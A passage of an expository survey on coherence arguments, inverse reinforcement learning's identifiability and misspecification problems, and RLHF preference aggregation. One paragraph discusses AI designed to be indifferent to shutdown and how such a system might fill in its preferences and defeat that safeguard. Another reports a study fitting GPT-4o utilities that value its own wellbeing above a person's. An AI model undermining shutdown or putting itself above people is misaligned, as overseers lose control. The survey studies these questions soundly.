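The first investor wants to move money from state 3 to state 1, and the second wants the reverse, but neither can because the only risky asset pays the same in both states. If they could share their risks, a dollar in state 2 would be the most valuable, since total wealth is lowest there. Because they can't, each investor most wants money in the state where she is nearly broke. Every set of state prices that fits the market makes a dollar in state 2 cheaper than a dollar in at least one of the other states. Hens and Reichlin admit that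 examples like this, in which no falling kernel fits the prices, need extreme assumptions about the distribution of wealth.

### Why nobody can exploit a market

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, looked for the utility function that financial markets maximise and found that economists had shown that a market need not have one. His question came from coherence arguments, which typically begin with circular preferences. If someone prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a plum and a plum to an apple, a trader can charge her a penny for each swap indefinitely. Many people in AI alignment concluded from such cases that anyone who can't be exploited must act as if she maximised expected utility. This matters to them because they expect advanced AI systems to be hard to exploit. Markets are hard to exploit too, which is why Wentworth looked for their utility function, as he explains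 in an AXRP interview, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*.

In the interview, Wentworth imagines a group of traders who together own 100 Apple shares and 100 Google shares, and later own 150 of each. The rate at which they will then trade one for the other depends on which of them became rich. Suppose one trader always keeps 80 percent of her wealth in Apple and the rest in Google, and another does the reverse. If they are equally rich, the two shares have the same price. If the first has two thirds of the wealth, an Apple share is worth one and a half Google shares. If an outsider offers five Google shares for four Apple shares, someone will accept in the first case but not in the second, although the group owns the same shares in both.

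Wentworth inferred that a market has incomplete preferences, meaning that for some pairs of outcomes, the traders as a group won't move from either one to the other. For instance, they won't redistribute wealth among themselves, because anyone who would lose by it would refuse. The group won't accept a series of trades that leads back to where it started, but no single utility function describes its choices. Wentworth proposed modeling such a system as a committee whose members each have a utility function and a veto.

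### Contracts between the traders

Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, replied that Wentworth had defined the outcomes too narrowly. A group can have preferences about who owns what as well as about the totals, which makes the distribution of wealth part of the outcome instead of a hidden influence on it. Wentworth answered that a group whose members have vetoes would still pass up gains. Suppose one offer would give Ann three dollars and cost Bob two, and another would give Bob three and cost Ann two. If each vetoes the offer that hurts them, both offers fail, although accepting both would leave each a dollar richer.

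Soares thought sensible traders would avoid this by agreeing in advance to accept both offers, or by compensating each other afterwards. They would need some shared idea of a fair split, since utility functions alone don't provide a way to compare one person's gain with another's. Wentworth came to agree, at least for intelligent traders.

*Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) retracts the earlier claim and develops Soares's reply. In its main example, John and David share a pizza and can trade it for another only if both agree. John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy. David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. John vetoes trading mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes trading anchovy for pepperoni.

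Suppose John and David are equally likely to have a mushroom pizza and be offered anchovy, or to have an anchovy pizza and be offered pepperoni. With their vetoes, they keep what they have, so they get mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time. If they sign a contract beforehand to give up both vetoes, they get anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time. They eat as much anchovy as before, but they get pepperoni instead of mushroom, which both prefer. If the case where David must give up his veto is three times as likely as the case where John must, the contract can require David to give his up with a probability of only one third, and the amount of anchovy again stays the same.

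Wentworth and Lorell argue that a group can gain from such a contract whenever it prefers one outcome to a second but has no preference between a third outcome and either of those two. Once no such gains remain, a single utility function describes the group's choices. The essay's alternative title for economists is "Complete Markets Have Complete Preferences", and its idea is close to Constantinides's. Traders who can make every useful contract in advance will share risks as a planner would, with weights they settle at the start.

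Wentworth and Lorell present the argument as a sketch and list several gaps. John and David think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. A more realistic contract would have to specify how to respond to new information. The two must also expect the same offers. If they don't, there may be no contract that both find attractive, though they might then bet against each other or buy insurance. This last gap matters for real markets because investors constantly disagree.

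They also ask economists who deny that markets have a representative agent, "why ain't you rich yet?" If traders are missing out on gains, someone should be able to design contracts that capture them and charge a fee. But nobody has, partly because an insurer can't easily tell bad luck from lack of effort, and people who will enter the market in twenty years can't sign anything today. The household spending data that help explain the equity premium also suggest that people leave large risks unshared. Soares accepted that many existing systems fail to take such gains, and limited his stronger claim to highly capable ones.

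### Whether avoiding losses requires a utility function

The philosopher Elliott Thornley attacked an earlier step of the coherence argument. He argued that no theorem states that people who don't maximise expected utility will end up with something worse than they could have had. In the best-known result that people cite, von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences fit an expected utility function if and only if they satisfy four axioms. The theorem contains no claim about exploitation. One axiom, completeness, requires that for any two options the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them.

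Being indifferent between two options is different from having incomplete preferences. Someone may favour neither a job in Paris nor a job in Nairobi, even after the Paris employer adds a dollar to the salary. Her preferences are then incomplete, because if she had been indifferent, the extra dollar would have made her prefer Paris. A trader might try to exploit this by getting her to swap the improved Paris job for the Nairobi job, and then the Nairobi job for the original Paris job. She would have lost a dollar, even though neither swap gave her a job she liked less than the one she gave up.

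Thornley answers that she can follow a rule of refusing any option worse than one she has already turned down. After giving up the improved Paris job, she refuses the original one and keeps the job in Nairobi. The rule protects her from every scheme of this kind. If she knows which offers are coming and plans ahead, it never forces her to act against a preference. She can therefore avoid exploitation without a utility function.

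Thornley's rule prevents losses, whereas Wentworth and Lorell's contract secures gains that a person with incomplete preferences would otherwise miss. The distinction matters for Thornley's proposal to use incomplete preferences to build AI systems that don't resist being switched off. An AI with no preference between an early shutdown and a late one would have no reason to spend resources changing the timing. Wentworth and Lorell reply that if such a system can commit itself in advance, it may gain by filling in the missing preferences, which could remove the safeguard. They argue that designers would have to find a way around this incentive for the proposal to work.

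## Inferring a reward function from one agent's behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from an easier case than a market, which may have no utility function to find. There is one agent with a reward function, and an observer can watch it for as long as she likes. She usually knows what each action leads to. Even so, she can't work out what the agent wants without assuming how it turns its wants into actions, and a small mistake in that assumption can make her answer very wrong.

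### Three models of how an agent chooses

The observer needs to know how the agent weighs future rewards. Researchers usually assume the agent multiplies a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. The observer also needs a transition model, which gives the probability of each next state after each action. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted rewards the agent can expect afterwards.

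Most methods use one of three behavioural models, which Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare. An optimal agent always takes an action with the highest value. A Boltzmann-rational agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ with a probability proportional to

$$e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the action's value if the agent acts optimally from then on, and $\beta$ measures how reliably it picks the better action. If $\beta$ is 1 and one of two actions is worth one unit more than the other, the agent takes it 73 percent of the time. In the third model, maximum causal entropy, the agent gets a bonus for keeping its choices random, on top of its ordinary reward.

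Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy agents both choose at random, but they can favour different actions. Suppose one door leads to a room with a single option worth 1, and another to a room with two options worth 0.9 each. Ignoring discounting, a Boltzmann-rational agent with a $\beta$ of 1 slightly prefers the first door. A maximum-entropy agent whose entropy bonus has a weight of 1 takes the second door 64 percent of the time, because it gets a bonus for choosing at random between the two options there.

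Economists have used the maximum-entropy model since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice. In these models, such as the one Rust used in 1987 to study when a bus company replaced its engines, the agent always takes the best action, but its payoffs include random shocks that the economist can't see. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that the two models give exactly the same choice probabilities if the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve) with the right average and spread. An agent with hidden shocks prefers the room with two options because it can take whichever turns out better that day. No record of an agent's actions can show whether it likes randomness or has reasons the observer doesn't know about.

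### Different rewards, same behaviour

Many reward functions can fit the same behaviour even if the observer knows the behavioural model, the discount factor and the transition model exactly. Suppose a woman with a discount factor of 0.9 is walking home and can stop at a café, which she must leave at the next step. We add 9 to her reward for choosing the café and subtract 10 from her reward for leaving it. When she decides whether to stop, the change is worth 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. Once she is inside, every way of leaving is worse by 10, so her preferences among them don't change. She therefore behaves exactly as before.

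This is an example of potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. It gives each state $s$ an arbitrary number $\Phi(s)$ and changes the reward to

$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,E[\Phi(s')] - \Phi(s)$$

where $s'$ is the next state. In the example, $\Phi$ is 10 in the café and 0 everywhere else. The usual definition applies the change to each possible next state separately, but in a fixed environment only the average matters to the agent.

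Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out every reward function that fits a given policy in the maximum-entropy model. The observer can choose any value $v(s)$ for each state, and exactly one reward function will then fit both those values and the policy:

$$R(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,E[v(s')]$$

Here $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $\lambda$ is the weight on the randomness bonus. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 40 rewards to find. The policy gives only 30 independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to one, so the reward function still has 10 degrees of freedom. Magnac and Thesmar proved a similar result for dynamic discrete choice in 2002.

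An observer can infer from behaviour how good an action looks to the agent compared with the alternatives, but not how much of its appeal comes from the immediate reward and how much from what follows. The observer can move value from one to the other without changing the predicted behaviour, much as an economist can move a factor between beliefs and the pricing kernel without changing any asset price.

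If the environment stays the same, this ambiguity does no harm, because shaped rewards rank all policies in the same order. But suppose the café becomes popular and turns people away half the time. Under the altered reward function, the woman still gains 9 whenever she chooses the café but loses the 10 only half the time. An observer who inferred that function would overestimate the café's appeal by 4.5 and might wrongly predict that she will keep trying to get in.

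### A second environment or an extra assumption

Cao and colleagues prove that a second set of observations can remove almost all of the ambiguity. If an observer sees behaviour under the same reward function with two different discount factors, or in two environments whose transition models differ enough, she can work out the reward function up to a constant, which doesn't affect any choice.

For instance, suppose two people share the same immediate rewards for a training course and for a holiday, and their choices are as random as in the examples above. One of them ignores the future and chooses the course 27 percent of the time, so its immediate reward must be 1 lower than the holiday's. The other has a discount factor of 0.9 and chooses the course 73 percent of the time, so its total value to her is 1 higher. The rewards that follow the course must therefore be worth 2 more to her today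 than those that follow the holiday.

The observer has to know both discount factors and that the two people have the same rewards. Cao and colleagues also warn that if the two situations are too similar, small errors in the estimated choice probabilities can cause large errors in the inferred rewards.

Economists often rely on one environment and an extra assumption instead. Following Magnac and Thesmar, they fix the reward of one action in every state, such as replacing the engine in Rust's study, and can then calculate the rewards of all the other actions. Kang calls this a normalization, because it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent. But if the fixed rewards are wrong, economists recover a shaped version of the true reward function, which may give wrong predictions when the environment changes.

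Machine learning researchers have tried to learn from data how to separate immediate reward from future value. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning trains a classifier to distinguish an expert's behaviour from an imitator's, and builds potential shaping into the classifier's formula. Kang shows that even if the training works perfectly, the observer learns from the classifier only how likely the expert is to take each action, which the observer could have found by counting. Inferring the reward from these probabilities requires several more conditions, including that rewards depend only on the state and that the outcome of each action is certain.

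### Inferring goals and biases together

People forget things, procrastinate and misjudge odds, so an observer would like to learn their biases along with their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an observer can't learn both from behaviour alone. A planner, in their terms, is the process that turns a person's reward function into a policy, including all her biases. For any reward function, some planner produces the observed policy. One such planner outputs that policy whatever the reward function is.

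Suppose a chess player leaves her queen undefended and loses. She may have wanted to win and overlooked the threat, or wanted to lose and played well. Watching a thousand more games wouldn't settle which, because both explanations could account for those games too. Armstrong and Mindermann add, using a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, that an observer who knows nothing about how the player turns her goals into moves can't rule out making a serious mistake on her behalf. Whatever the observer does, some reward function that fits the player's moves would make the loss of reward at least half as large as the worst possible loss.

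Choosing the simplest theory that fits the data, as scientists often do, gives little reason to reject some absurd explanations of an agent's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward function. With one more step, which applies the planner to the reward function, that program outputs the policy. So no pair that fits the behaviour can be much simpler than the policy. Some absurd pairs are hardly more complex than the policy. One is a perfectly rational agent that gets a reward of 1 for whatever it actually does and 0 for anything else. Another is an agent that wants nothing and just follows the policy.

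A realistic description of a person would probably need a longer program. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner has to include many such details, along with judgements about which of them are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that this requires a longer program, and they present the claim as a conjecture. They do prove that reversing both the reward function and the planner leaves the policy unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program's length. Favouring shorter programs therefore doesn't distinguish a person's goals from their opposite.

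The length of a program depends on the programming language, and the realistic pair could be the shortest in a contrived language. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language in which operations like reversing a sign are short, which seems reasonable. Even if the shortest program for a person's policy represents her goals and plans how to reach them, which is plausible because that would be an efficient way to generate her behaviour, the observer would still need something other than simplicity to decide which part of the program represents the goals.

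People often judge each other's goals and mistakes, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and how sensibly they act, and that they don't learn these assumptions from observation. An observer could adopt similar assumptions and learn the rest from data.

### Learning the biases from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested two assumptions of this kind on simulated agents. The agents moved around small grids in which some squares carried rewards. Some agents were optimal, while others were short-sighted, tempted by nearby rewards, or too confident or not confident enough about where their moves would take them. There was also a noisy version of each. A neural network learned the planner from thousands of demonstrations, and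 the researchers used it to infer the rewards. They then measured how much true reward an optimal agent would earn by pursuing the inferred rewards:

| What the observer assumes | Average share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| The agent is optimal | 67% |
| The agent is Boltzmann-rational | 80% |
| True rewards are known for most tasks; planner learned | 90% |
| The agent is close to optimal; planner learned | 86% |
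| No starting assumption; planner learned | 3% |

Learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but neural networks plan imprecisely. When the demonstrations came from an optimal agent, the observer could earn 98 percent of the possible reward with an exact planning formula, but about 87 percent when the network had to learn the planner. Shah and colleagues say that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the biases, although both are about ten percentage points in their averages.

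The version with no starting assumption predicted behaviour best. When the researchers moved the walls, it correctly predicted 72 percent of an optimal agent's moves, compared with 64 percent for the version that assumed the agent was close to optimal. Yet the rewards it inferred were almost worthless, so accurate predictions are poor evidence that an observer has found the right goals. All of these agents were simple simulations, and a real person's biases may vary from task to task.

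A bias can even help an observer who knows about it to infer a person's reward function. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a person can reach either of two rewards only by risking a fall into a hole. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so the observer can't tell from her behaviour which she prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one. The paper also finds that treating a biased person as rational apart from random errors can be worse than ignoring her behaviour.

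### Which mistakes a behavioural model can tolerate

No model of human behaviour will be exactly right, so observers need to know which errors in their model matter. Skalse and Abate (2023) worked this out for the three standard models. They asked whether an observer with unlimited data would infer a reward function with the same best policies as the true one or, more strictly, one that ranks all policies in the same order.

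| Assumed model | Mistakes that leave the best policies right | Mistakes that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None; the ranking may be wrong even if the model is correct |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, as long as the agent takes the best actions most often in every state | Only a wrong value of $\beta$ |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, with no simple description | Only a wrong weight on randomness |

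The Boltzmann-rational model is therefore fairly robust if the observer only wants to know what would be best for the agent, because the agent's errors don't need to follow the assumed formula. But none of the models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong transition model.

Suppose an agent can have reward A now or reward B in five steps, and takes A. Its choice shows that A is worth more than $\gamma^5$B, where $\gamma$ is the agent's discount factor. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 concludes that B is worth less than 1.7 times as much as A. If the true factor is 0.5, B may be worth up to 32 times as much as A.

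Suppose B is actually worth 20 A. If the observer later has to choose for the agent between 2 A now and B in one step, she will take the 2 A, because she thinks B in one step is worth at most 1.5 A. It would be worth 10 A to the agent.

That is a large error in the discount factor. If the true factor were 0.89, the upper limit on B would be 1.8 A instead of 1.7 A, which hardly matters. In their 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate expected small errors to have small effects in general, but a year later they proved that this is not guaranteed.

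### Why small errors can have large effects

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 (they rank all policies in the same order) to 1 (they rank them in opposite orders). Two unrelated reward functions are typically about 0.5 apart. If the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, no method based on a standard model can guarantee a distance of less than 0.5 from the true reward function. This holds in every environment where the agent's actions affect what happens next.

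The café example shows why. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.90 can't tell the woman's true reward function from one that adds 90 for choosing the café and subtracts 100 for leaving it, because the two changes appear to cancel out (90 − 0.90 × 100 = 0). If her discount factor is really 0.89, the changes would be worth 1 to her. If they were 9 million and 10 million instead, they would be worth 100,000, and the café would matter more than anything else in her life. In the observer's model, the true and altered reward functions fit her behaviour equally well, so a method that relies only on fit could return either.

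Errors in the transition model have a similar effect. Suppose a robot moves on a slippery floor, where an attempt to go right moves it straight to the right, diagonally up or diagonally down with equal probability. One reward function gives it 1 for each outcome, and another gives it 2 for each diagonal and −1 for going straight. Both average 1, so the robot behaves the same way with either. On a dry floor, where it always goes straight, the first would make it go right and the second would make it avoid doing so. An observer who believes the floor is dry will see the robot going right and conclude that it is rewarded for moving straight to the right, even if the second reward function is the true one.

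Skalse and Abate also prove that small errors in the observed policy can reverse the inferred preferences. A Boltzmann-rational agent that barely prefers action A to action B might choose A 50.25 percent of the time. An agent with an equally weak preference for B would choose A 49.75 percent of the time. An observer would need about 160,000 observations to reliably tell the first agent from one with no preference.

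An agent with such weak preferences loses little if the observer gets them wrong, so someone who cares about the size of the loss may find this theorem less worrying than the ones about discount factors and transition models. Skalse and Abate's distance ignores the overall size of the rewards, so reversing a weak preference gives as large a distance as reversing a strong one. Ruling out small rewards doesn't avoid the problem, because large rewards can also nearly cancel, as they do in the café example.

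### People who don't have a discount factor

Behavioural research suggests that many people discount hyperbolically, giving a reward $t$ steps away a weight of $1/(1+kt)$. This can make them change their minds as time passes. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of someone with $k = 1$ who is considering a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and enjoying the results a step later has a reward of 30. At the start, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it looks worthwhile. Once she has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and she would rather go home.

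Her behaviour depends on how she deals with this conflict. If she sticks to her original plan, she buys the membership and exercises. If she doesn't foresee her change of mind, she buys it and goes home. If she does foresee it, she never buys it. So the same rewards lead to three different policies. An observer who saw her pay and go home, and assumed she was optimal and had a constant discount factor, would have to conclude that she enjoys buying memberships or going home from the gym.

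Skalse and Abate prove that even if we know how such a person discounts, her behaviour doesn't, in general, contain enough information to identify the policy that would be best for her. The result covers every form of discounting other than the standard $\gamma^t$.

### When small errors do limited harm

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They agree that someone could construct a tiny bias that causes an enormous error in the inferred rewards. But they prove that, under certain conditions, the error in the rewards is at most proportional to the error in the behavioural model. The main condition is that changing the best-fitting reward function in any direction quickly worsens the fit to the data.

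Skalse and Abate object that this condition requires a single best-fitting reward function, while potential shaping usually makes many fit equally well. They add that Hong and colleagues don't establish whether the condition is likely to hold in practice. They also criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring error as the ordinary distance between two lists of rewards, because a very weak preference is then close to its exact opposite.

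The two sets of results are compatible. Skalse and Abate's theorems are about guarantees that cover every possible reward function, and the counterexamples often involve huge rewards that almost cancel. An observer with good reason to exclude such functions may be much safer, but she has to be sure that she isn't excluding the true one. For example, Skalse and Abate note in their 2023 paper that a wrong discount factor does not affect which policies are best if only one transition in the environment carries a reward. The choice between A and B is also simple enough that a small error in the discount factor has little effect.

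Some experimental evidence supports improving behavioural models gradually. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that in the experiments in *Human irrationality*, wrong models caused large errors in the inferred rewards, but more accurate models reduced them. They also point out that the true reward may not matter if the aim is only to imitate someone. But it matters a great deal if an AI system is supposed to pursue her goals in situations she has never faced.

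### Asking better questions

An observer who can choose the agent's options can test her assumptions directly. In the example of A and B, she could offer a choice between B now and ten As now. Neither option involves a delay, so the discount factor doesn't matter. If ten As are worth ten times as much as one and the agent takes B, then B is worth more than ten times as much as A. The agent's earlier decision to take A instead of waiting five steps for B then implies a discount factor below 0.63, which rules out the assumed 0.9.

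Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023) developed a general method of this kind for measuring attitudes to risk, with automated financial advice as one application. The observer starts with a finite list of possible attitudes, each of which can include a discount factor, and asks the agent to show what it would do in a series of environments. Cheng and colleagues prove that the observer will eventually identify the right attitude by asking about enough randomly chosen environments. In simulations, the observer identified it much faster when the environments were designed based on earlier answers. The method requires the true attitude to be on the list and the agent to answer optimally.

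Most inverse reinforcement learning methods assume that the agent is indifferent to risk. Lazzati and Metelli (2024) instead give the agent a utility function over the total reward it collects. An observer who already knows the rewards can then infer the agent's attitude to risk from its behaviour, although several utility functions may still fit. This avoids mistaking caution for a dislike of whatever the agent is avoiding, but only if the observer can learn the rewards some other way.

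Skalse and Abate recommend combining demonstrations with other kinds of data and checking the inferred rewards before relying on them. Asking people questions is an obvious way to get such data, but comparing answers works best when they come from the same person, and AI developers often pool answers from many people.

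## Fitting one reward to many people, or one utility to a language model

Developers train chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude partly on people's judgments of which of two answers is better. They usually fit one reward function to all the judgments, as if one person had made them, so disagreements between people can distort the result. Researchers also ask language models to choose between pairs of outcomes and fit a utility function to each model's choices. Such a function can predict the model's answers to similar questions very well but be of little use for predicting its behavior in other situations.

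### One noisy judge

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A reward model gives each answer a score $r$, and developers adjust it to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. They then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. The Bradley–Terry model turns scores into probabilities:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}}$$

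If raters choose one of two answers 73 percent of the time, a Boltzmann-rational choice model treats the other 27 percent of choices as random errors by one judge. But the pooled data would look the same if 73 percent of raters always preferred that answer and 27 percent always preferred the other.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a judgment but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. They imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose that seeing this information is worth minus one unit to 80 percent of users and plus ten units to the other 20 percent. Showing it would raise the average by 1.2 units, but 80 percent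 of the judgments favor leaving it out, so the chatbot learns to omit it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the fitted scores rank the options by Borda count, a measure named after a voting rule, when data are unlimited and raters compare every pair equally often. An option's Borda count is the share of comparisons it wins, averaged over the other options.

### How a third option changes the winner

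Suppose 60 percent of raters rank three answers A, B, C, from best to worst, and 40 percent rank them B, C, A:

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

B gets the highest score, although most raters prefer A to B. The scores imply that raters choose B over A 58 percent of the time, but they do so only 40 percent of the time. If the developers had left C out, A would have won by 60 to 40. A would also have won if raters had compared A with B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs. The fitted reward therefore depends on which answers the developers chose to compare, even when no rater's opinion changes.

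B may still be the better answer. Suppose the majority value A at 1, B at 0.9 and C at 0, while the minority value B at 1, C at 0.5 and A at 0. B then averages 0.94 and A averages 0.60. But if the majority value B at only 0.1, and the minority value C at 0.95 and A at 0.9, B averages 0.46 and A averages 0.96. Each group ranks the answers the same way in both cases, so the raters would make the same choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons like these.

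They also show that the usual method does get this order right if the differences between raters act like independent random noise with the same distribution for every answer. The condition fails if information about Pell Grants divides users more than other content does.

One can also defend the Borda count as a compromise. A chatbot that gives everyone the same answer can't satisfy everyone, and B is nobody's last choice. The Borda count tends to give extreme values less weight than an ordinary average does. This hurts the low-income students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A developer might reasonably want such an average, but she might not want raters to be able to manipulate it. If the raters who like A best pretended to like B least, B's Borda count would fall to 40 percent and A would win.

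### Scores with a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores. One version estimates a mean and a variance for each answer, and another estimates the probability of each score on a fixed list. Where raters disagree, the range can stay wide no matter how much data the developers collect.

In the three-answer example, the mean-and-variance version can match all three results almost exactly by giving A a slightly higher mean than B and a much wider spread. A developer who went by the means would choose A, and one who wanted to avoid very low scores would choose B.

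Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on data from Anthropic, in which raters judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. When developers pool these data, the standard each rater used becomes hidden context. The researchers then gave the reward models pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer:

| Reward model | Scores the harmful answer higher | Agrees with raters about helpfulness |
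|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Fixed list of scores, both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Same, using the 1st percentile of each range | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Ranking answers by the low end of their range roughly halved the standard model's error rate on jailbreaks but reduced agreement about helpfulness by two percentage points. The researchers tested only the reward models and did not train chatbots with them. The method worked because the two standards disagreed about the harmful answers. It could also lower the ranking of information about Pell Grants, which is much more useful to some users than to others.

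### How much average value a method can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask how far the usual method can fall short of the highest possible average utility. They call the single judge it fits a "mythical" user. In their model, each real user follows her own Bradley–Terry formula, with utilities between 0 and 1 multiplied by $\beta$. At $\beta = 5$, a user who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99 percent of the time. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest possible average utility to the average utility the method achieves.

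Some distortion is unavoidable if each user makes only one comparison. Suppose 20 percent of users value answer A at 1 and all the others at 0, while 80 percent value A at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. At $\beta = 5$, every answer, including A, wins about half of its comparisons. No method can identify A as the best answer from these data, although its average utility is 0.20 and that of the others is 0.08. The minority's preference for A is ten times as strong as the majority's preference against it, but the minority chooses A 99 percent of the time, and a stronger preference could hardly raise that rate.

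At this value of $\beta$, the unavoidable loss is a factor of about 2.5. Gölz and colleagues prove that choosing the answer with the highest fitted score never loses more than a factor of 6.4. But in practice, developers also limit how far training can move a chatbot from its original behaviour. The worst-case loss can then grow exponentially with $\beta$, and for some ways of choosing which pairs to compare, it has no upper limit.

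This can happen when most comparisons involve a popular answer that the chatbot rarely produces. The scores of two other answers then mostly reflect how each does against the popular one. If the limit on training keeps the popular answer rare, the chatbot has to choose between the other two by these scores, and may choose the one that is far worse for the average user.

Nash learning from human feedback avoids this problem by not fitting scores. It trains a policy to do at least as well as any other permitted policy when raters compare their answers. Gölz and colleagues prove that its loss never exceeds the unavoidable factor, which is 2.5 at $\beta = 5$. In the three-answer example, it would select A, which a majority prefers to each of the others, even if B had the higher average value.

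These are worst cases, so they don't measure how much value real chatbots lose. A good average can also hide a group of users who do badly, and *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) studies distortion group by group. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reviews the links between reward models and voting. It repeats Dai and Fleisig's caution that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a chatbot can give a vast number of answers and changes as developers collect more data.

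### Utilities fitted to a language model's choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes by answering only "A" or "B". The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. The researchers asked each question several times and in both orders, then estimated a mean and a variance for each outcome's utility with the same formula that distributional preference learning uses for raters.

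Larger models gave more coherent answers. They chose more decisively, and in the largest ones fewer than 1 percent of randomly chosen triples of outcomes produced circular preferences. A fitted utility function also predicted larger models' other choices better, and the utility of a gamble was closer to the probability-weighted average of its prizes' utilities. On open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time.

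Some of the fitted utilities were disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. To calculate such exchange rates, they fitted a curve to the utility of saving $N$ lives in each country:

$$U(N) = a \ln N + b$$

If two countries have the same $a$, the exchange rate between them is $e^{(b_1 - b_2)/a}$. When a model's choices depend only weakly on the number of lives, $a$ is small, and a slight difference in $b$ produces a large exchange rate. With $a = 0.1$, for example, a gap of 0.23 in $b$ gives a rate of ten to one. Yet if each utility has a standard deviation of 1, the model chooses the country with the higher $b$ only 56 percent of the time when the numbers of lives are equal.

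### Changes of wording and format

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the way they asked questions affected the utilities of GPT-4o and a smaller version of it. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased them, relabelled the options, and placed them after long passages about software. The utilities barely changed. When two outcomes were close in utility, models often chose the same letter whichever order the outcomes came in. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference, because averaging over both orders made the utilities better at predicting choices.

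None of these checks let the model decline to choose. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries. It favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no middle option, but chose "no preference" every time on a five-point scale.

The model may still have a preference despite its neutral answers, since its developers may have trained it to give the socially acceptable reply. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that a model may deny such preferences when asked directly. But the forced choices don't show how the model would act if it could treat the lives as equal.

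In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect when they compared two rankings of 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, for each of 24 models: one based on the values the model endorsed and one based on its choices in written dilemmas. When they forced a choice in both settings, agreement between the rankings varied widely from model to model. When they allowed neutral answers about values but not in the dilemmas, agreement rose markedly. For one large Llama model, the correlation went from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When they allowed neutral answers in both, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, partly because so few definite choices remained.

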